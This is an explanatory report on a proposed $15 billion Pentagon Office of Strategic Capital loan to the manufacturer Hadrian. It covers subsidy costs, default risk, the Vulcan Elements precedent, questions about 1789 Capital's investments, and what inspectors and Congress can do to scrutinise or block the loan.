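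The Pentagon now assumes an average subsidy rate of about 10% for OSC's loans, which would put the cost of a $15 billion loan at $1.5 billion. That may be too low for Hadrian, because the Pentagon expects many growing companies to need a higher rate and Hadrian is one of the riskier kinds of borrower. At 20%, the cost would be $3 billion. The budget request also says OSC needs flexibility "not to charge undue cash interest" to such companies. Charging less interest makes the payments easier but raises the subsidy, because the government collects less.

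The Congressional Research Service gives the money Congress has provided and the most OSC may lend with it. The last column shows how much lending that money would support at 10%.

| Source | Money for credit subsidy | Legal limit on lending | Lending it supports at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget law, critical minerals | $500 million | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| 2025 budget law, other covered technologies | $1 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
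| Regular fiscal 2026 budget | $97.8 million | $4.4 billion | About $1 billion |

OSC's director, David Lorch, has described its lending authority as "over $210 billion." At a 10% subsidy rate, the office would run out of money long before it lent that much. A single $15 billion loan would use all $1.5 billion from the 2025 law, and a third of that funding is for critical minerals.

OSC has already committed some of the rest. If the loans to Wolfspeed, Performance Drone Works and Neros each cost 10% of the amount lent and drew on the $1 billion, about $720 million would remain. With the regular 2026 money, that would support roughly $8 billion in new loans, a little over half of the reported $15 billion. Deals that the Pentagon says it has agreed to but not announced could reduce this further.

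This may be one reason the Pentagon disputes the $15 billion. OSC would need a subsidy rate below 5% to lend that much from the remaining $720 million. That would mean treating Hadrian as less than half as risky as OSC's average borrower. OSC can't choose that rate on its own, because the White House budget office evaluates the final cost. OSC could instead commit to a few factories first and add others when it had more money.

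The Pentagon has asked for $20 billion more in fiscal 2027, which at 10% would support about $200 billion in loans. It wants Congress to provide this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the administration would keep pursuing such a bill whatever happened in the midterm elections, according to Defense Daily. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the money is far from certain. By law, OSC can't sign the loan until Congress has provided the money for it.

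The U.S. Code may also limit the loan. When OSC makes a direct loan, at least 80% of the capital for "the specific technology" must come from non-federal sources. If the rule applied to Hadrian's project alone, a $15 billion loan would require $60 billion from those sources. In its 2024 notice, OSC measured the share across a whole industry and did not expect the rule to hold back individual projects. Advanced manufacturing as a whole has plenty of private money, but a narrower category, such as automated munitions factories, might not have enough to meet the requirement.

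The official subsidy also leaves out part of the cost of risk. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* compares the usual budget method with a fair-value method, which includes what private investors would charge for taking the same risk. Federal student loans cost $3.6 billion by the usual method and $13.7 billion by the fair-value method. Loans to defense factories would probably also cost more by the fair-value method, because the borrowers could all lose sales at once if military spending fell.

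### Who pays if Hadrian defaults

In a default, taxpayers would bear most of the loss. If Hadrian borrowed the full $15 billion, made three yearly payments and then stopped, it would still owe about $13.6 billion. If the government recovered 40% of that by selling the factories, it would lose about $8.1 billion. The $1.5 billion credit subsidy would cover part of that, and the Treasury would have to absorb the remaining $6.6 billion or so. Under federal credit law, this would happen automatically, without a new vote in Congress.

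A 10% subsidy is an average, which works best across many loans. If OSC made a hundred loans of $150 million, it could absorb a few defaults because most borrowers would repay. With a single $15 billion loan, the government would probably lose either nothing or several times what it had set aside.

Hadrian's shareholders, including 1789 Capital, could lose the roughly $2 billion they had invested, but would owe nothing more unless they had guaranteed the loan. With the government lending $15 billion, they would have supplied about 12% of the total funding but would keep most of the gain if the factories succeeded. This would give them a reason to favor a faster and riskier expansion than a lender would want.

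If OSC split the $15 billion evenly across the factories and paid in stages, and Hadrian failed after three factories, the government would have paid out $3.75 billion instead of the full amount.

The Pentagon might be reluctant to close the factories even if Hadrian stopped paying, because it might still need the parts. It could let Hadrian postpone payments, place more orders or look for another manufacturer to take over the plants. OSC could prepare for a takeover by requiring Hadrian to let a new operator use Opus after a default, since the factories might be worth much less without the software that runs them.

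## Whether staff objections can affect the decision

Pentagon staff can slow the Hadrian loan, change its terms or persuade their superiors to drop it, but they can't veto it. The director of the Office of Strategic Capital, a political appointee, makes the decision. The best-documented precedent is the loan to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, which a White House adviser reportedly requested and staff had only weeks to review. Published coverage doesn't report anything similar for Hadrian. Outside investigators might expose any interference, but they could not stop the Pentagon from signing the loan.

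### What a staff review can do

The staff's doubts about growth and hiring would matter most if the director agreed with them. He could then decline the loan, ask for a better plan or lend for fewer factories. OSC does turn companies away. Defense Department records that ProPublica reviewed for its investigation of the Vulcan loan show that the Pentagon considered and rejected Patriot Critical Minerals, a tungsten mining company in Nevada. The records did not include a reason.

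Staff can also make a loan more expensive to approve. If they judge Hadrian more likely to default, OSC needs a larger credit subsidy before it can sign. The White House budget office evaluates the final figure, but political appointees run that office too.

A written objection can also make a director more careful, because auditors or members of Congress may read it later. That only helps if staff have had time to find the problem and feel free to write it down.

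People who have worked with OSC told ProPublica that its new leaders, who include former Wall Street executives, want to make as many deals as possible. That gives the leaders a reason to hurry, and an employee who asks for two more months to check a hiring plan would slow them down.

### How Vulcan got its loan

A Harvard Business School student started Vulcan in 2023. The company had raised less than $10 million by around March 2025, when its first factory opened. It makes rare-earth magnets for equipment such as drones and satellites, and China dominates the supply of the materials used to make them. The Pentagon therefore had a military reason to support a company like Vulcan, whoever suggested it.

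In August 2025 Vulcan announced $65 million in new investment, some of it from 1789 Capital. OSC staff learned around September or October that the White House wanted the office to lend to the company. In November the Pentagon announced the $620 million loan, subject to conditions it did not detail. Vulcan had fewer than 50 employees. Its estimated valuation rose from around $200 million near the time 1789 first invested to around $2 billion after the announcement.

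ProPublica, citing interviews and Defense Department records, reported that the request came from Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser and a friend of Trump Jr. A Pentagon official said the department was considering dozens of companies at the time, and Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had initiated. Another person involved recalled the message as "The call came from the White House: We have to get this done." Staff worked late nights to finish the review in weeks, though one normally takes many months. It is unclear whether the White House gave an order or made a recommendation.

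The fund manager Mare Liberum's experience gives a rough idea of how long OSC usually takes to review a loan. Fortune (2026) reported that OSC took about 10 months to vet the firm for a loan of up to $150 million. More than 386 firms had applied to that program and OSC had chosen 23, so Mare Liberum may have spent part of that time waiting. Still, Vulcan's loan was about four times as large. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Letter to DOD re Vulcan Elements Loan* (2026), it made up roughly 13% of all the capital OSC had committed by January 2026. A loan of that size would normally call for a longer review.

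Navarro, the Pentagon and Vulcan have rejected the suggestion of favoritism. Navarro called the story "fake news on steroids" and later texted ProPublica that it was "more fake news," without saying which facts were wrong. The Pentagon said it balances "lightning speed with rigorous diligence." Vulcan's founder had earlier told reporters that the company received no political favoritism, but Vulcan did not answer ProPublica's questions about Navarro. Faturechi said in an interview published by the Missouri public radio station KBIA (2026) that those involved described the choice as based on merit.

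Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said he had not spoken to Navarro about Vulcan and did not know how the deal came together. 1789 said it played no role and learned of the loan only when it became public.

Most of these statements are consistent with ProPublica's account. Navarro could have asked for the loan without telling Trump Jr. or 1789, and Pentagon officials could have rushed the review and still thought Vulcan a good choice. Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told ProPublica that presidential aides should not intervene in agencies' lending decisions, particularly when the president's family stands to gain, an objection that doesn't depend on what Trump Jr. knew.

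### Staff were rushed, but perhaps not overruled

ProPublica does not report that any employee opposed the Vulcan loan, so the case is evidence that the White House can shorten a staff review, but not that appointees will ignore a written objection. The Hadrian loan would test whether they will, because Pentagon staff have already recorded their doubts.

A smaller loan is better evidence of how such doubts can affect a decision. Along with the Vulcan deal, the Pentagon announced a conditional $80 million loan to Vulcan's partner, ReElement Technologies, which produces rare-earth elements and battery metals. According to ProPublica, Bloomberg later reported that the Pentagon might not make that loan. The Pentagon had become concerned about ReElement's revenue projections and ability to scale up its technology.

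Those concerns closely resemble the ones about Hadrian, and they endangered a loan even after the Pentagon had announced it. If OSC announced a conditional commitment to Hadrian, staff would still have time to raise problems before the final agreement. But officials would find it much harder to back out of a loan of several billion dollars that they had celebrated in public than to abandon an $80 million loan, which they could do without much embarrassment.

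### 1789 Capital's investments in Hadrian

Hadrian shares an investor and a potential lender with Vulcan, but the two cases also differ in important ways.

| | Vulcan Elements | Hadrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1789's investments | August 2025 | July 2025 and August 2026 |
| How the loan became public | The Pentagon announced it in November 2025 | ProPublica reported the talks in November 2026 |
| Who started it | Navarro, according to ProPublica | Hadrian, according to a White House official |
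| Length of staff review | Weeks | Unknown, with talks still early |
| Staff doubts | None reported | Growth and hiring |
| Employees | Fewer than 50 | 700 in August 2026 |

1789 first invested in Hadrian in July 2025, according to Faisal. It invested again in the August 2026 round, which Hadrian said included "major participation by 1789 Capital." About three and a half months later, ProPublica reported the loan talks. The gap for Vulcan was about three months.

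The similar timing looks suspicious, but how much it means depends on when Hadrian first proposed the loan, which is not public. The Pentagon documents mention the August round, so staff must have written at least some of them after it. If Hadrian made its proposal before the round closed, an investor who knew about it had a nonpublic reason to buy shares. If Hadrian made it in September or October, then 1789 could still have guessed in August that government money was coming, but could not have known about the proposal.

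1789's potential gain also depends on the size of its stake, which it has not disclosed. At the August valuation, a 1% stake in Hadrian is worth about $79 million and a 10% stake $787 million. If the loan doubled Hadrian's valuation, the stake's value would double too. Trump Jr. himself would gain less, since a partner in a venture firm usually receives only part of its profits. 1789 has not disclosed his share. Erfan, citing congressional investigators, writes that 1789 managed $150 million before Trump Jr. became a partner and has since reached $3 billion.

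Hadrian's chief executive, Chris Power, gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July 2026, according to campaign filings that Raw Story mentions. Federal law bars government contractors from making political donations, but their executives can give their own money. Many other wealthy people were also donating then, four months before the midterm elections. The donations are a reason to ask who Power spoke to about the loan, but they are not evidence that anyone changed the review because of them.

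### The replies about Hadrian

ProPublica asked the Pentagon whether the White House, Trump Jr. or 1789 had lobbied for the Hadrian loan. The Pentagon answered that no company gets preferential treatment and that political connections play "absolutely no role" in its funding decisions, according to Kimmins. The answer doesn't address whether anyone lobbied. The Pentagon gave ProPublica the same sentence about political connections when asked about Vulcan, so it seems to be a standard reply and is weak evidence about what happened with Hadrian.

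1789 said it does not get involved in government contracts that its companies seek. Alan Garten, Trump Jr.'s lawyer, denied that his client had helped get Hadrian considered for contracts or took any part in running the company. His denial is more specific than the Pentagon's but, as with Vulcan, it could be true even if an official had acted on his own to help a company linked to the president's son.

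As of December 5, 2026, published coverage of the loan talks contains no evidence of political interference in the Hadrian review. Even Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, lists the investments, the donations and the Vulcan case but no White House request on Hadrian's behalf. The White House official's account that Hadrian made the approach also suggests that this is not a repeat of Vulcan, although the White House is itself under suspicion.

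This is not yet very reassuring. ProPublica reported on Navarro about six months after the Vulcan loan was announced, and the Pentagon has not yet announced a loan to Hadrian.

### What investigators can demand

| Outside check | What it can compel | Can it stop the loan before signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's audit | Pentagon records, and company documents by subpoena | No, it can only recommend changes |
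| Raskin's letter to Hadrian | Nothing while he is in the minority | No |
| House committee subpoena, from January | Documents and testimony, though enforcement can be slow | No |
| Congress as a whole | Reports and conditions, if it writes them into law | Yes, by passing a law or refusing money the loan needs |

The audit that the Pentagon's inspector general announced on November 20 will examine whether the department followed the law when it issued awards. The notice that Dewey quotes specifically mentions "controls for preventing improper influence and safeguarding nonpublic information." Auditors will sample awards from all the military services and one defense agency, including contracts, loans, equity investments and "other transactions" (agreements outside the normal contracting rules). They will give priority to expensive awards and want to cover major industries, including rare-earth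 minerals, drones, rocketry and "super intelligence," the administration's term for AI.

Vulcan is an obvious candidate for an audit because it received a large loan and works in rare earths. The proposed Hadrian loan probably isn't a candidate, since the Pentagon has not awarded it, though auditors could choose Hadrian's $900 million Navy deal instead. Their findings on Vulcan would still help in judging the Hadrian loan, because the office that handled Vulcan's loan would also handle Hadrian's.

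The audit could also find that officials followed every rule and that the rules were too narrow. When Democratic senators asked the Pentagon how it had chosen Vulcan, it explained only how it handles conflicts of interest from employees' own financial holdings. An employee with no shares in Vulcan could satisfy those rules while working on a loan that benefited the president's son.

Under the Inspector General Act, the inspector general can examine the department's records, subpoena documents from companies, and publish a warning before an audit is finished, but cannot cancel a loan or order the director not to sign. Audits tend to be slow. The inspector general's report on the General Dynamics shell factory came out more than three and a half years after the Army's first award. The president can also remove an inspector general, which leaves the office open to some political pressure. Trump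 fired the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

### Raskin's request to Hadrian

Representative Jamie Raskin began investigating 1789 Capital in August 2026. He wants to know whether Trump Jr. used inside information to bring about or anticipate government decisions that helped the firm's companies (Swenson, 2026, *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm*). In September, the firm rejected his request for records (Turner, 2026, *1789 Capital Rejects Jamie Raskin Inquiry on Donald Trump Jr*). On November 23, Raskin wrote to Hadrian, Juul, Polymarket and the online firearms seller GrabAGun, asking each for two years of communications with 1789 and for other selected documents.

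Raskin's letter to Hadrian went out a day before ProPublica reported the loan talks, so he may not have known about them. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026) describes an inquiry into how the administration "spent $1 billion in taxpayer funds." That is close to the $980 million total for Hadrian's Navy and Army deals. If Raskin means those deals, "spent" is probably an overstatement, because the Navy's $900 million is a ceiling.

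Two years of messages would still cover both of 1789's investments and probably the period when Hadrian prepared its proposal. They could show whether the company discussed the loan with 1789 before the August round. They would be less useful for learning whether anyone pressured Pentagon staff, because messages about that would be in the government's files, and Raskin would have to ask the Pentagon and the White House for them.

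Trump Jr. and 1789 deny wrongdoing. Trump Jr. said at an Axios event in November, "I can see what they are saying. It doesn't make it so." 1789's lawyer, Bill Burck, said the firm had already explained the flaws in Raskin's understanding and that Raskin "never bothered to reply."

For now, Hadrian can decline Raskin's request without legal penalty because he leads the committee's minority. Republicans have already blocked an attempt by House Democrats to subpoena Trump Jr. about Vulcan. When Democrats take control in January 2027, Raskin is likely to become chairman, and House committees usually let their chairmen issue subpoenas.

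A company or official could still defy a House subpoena. The House could then vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. Navarro went to prison for defying a congressional subpoena, in a case the Justice Department brought under President Biden. The House could also sue, but a lawsuit might easily last longer than the loan review. Hadrian has a reason to cooperate anyway, because it depends on military programs that Congress funds.

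### Control of Congress from January

The Democrats who will soon run Congress took an interest in OSC before 1789 Capital invested in Hadrian. Warren raised concerns about a conflict of interest at OSC in July 2023, when Biden was president. After the Vulcan report, she and other Democrats asked the White House whether its officials had contacted agencies about other companies linked to the Trump family. A full answer would include any contact about Hadrian.

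Congress could pass a law forbidding the loan, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Congress could block a $15 billion loan much more easily by refusing new money, because OSC probably lacks the credit subsidy for a loan that size. It would have much less power over a $5 billion loan, which OSC could probably make from money it already has.

After the Hadrian decision, OSC will also need Congress to extend its lending authority, which expires before the new Congress's term ends. If the director expects to ask Democrats for that extension, he has a reason to take the staff's concerns seriously now, even if he disagrees.

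The Pentagon could try to sign the loan before the new Congress begins on January 3. In late November it called the talks "early", so it would have to finish the review in about six weeks. That is closer to the pace of the Vulcan loan than to the months staff normally take.
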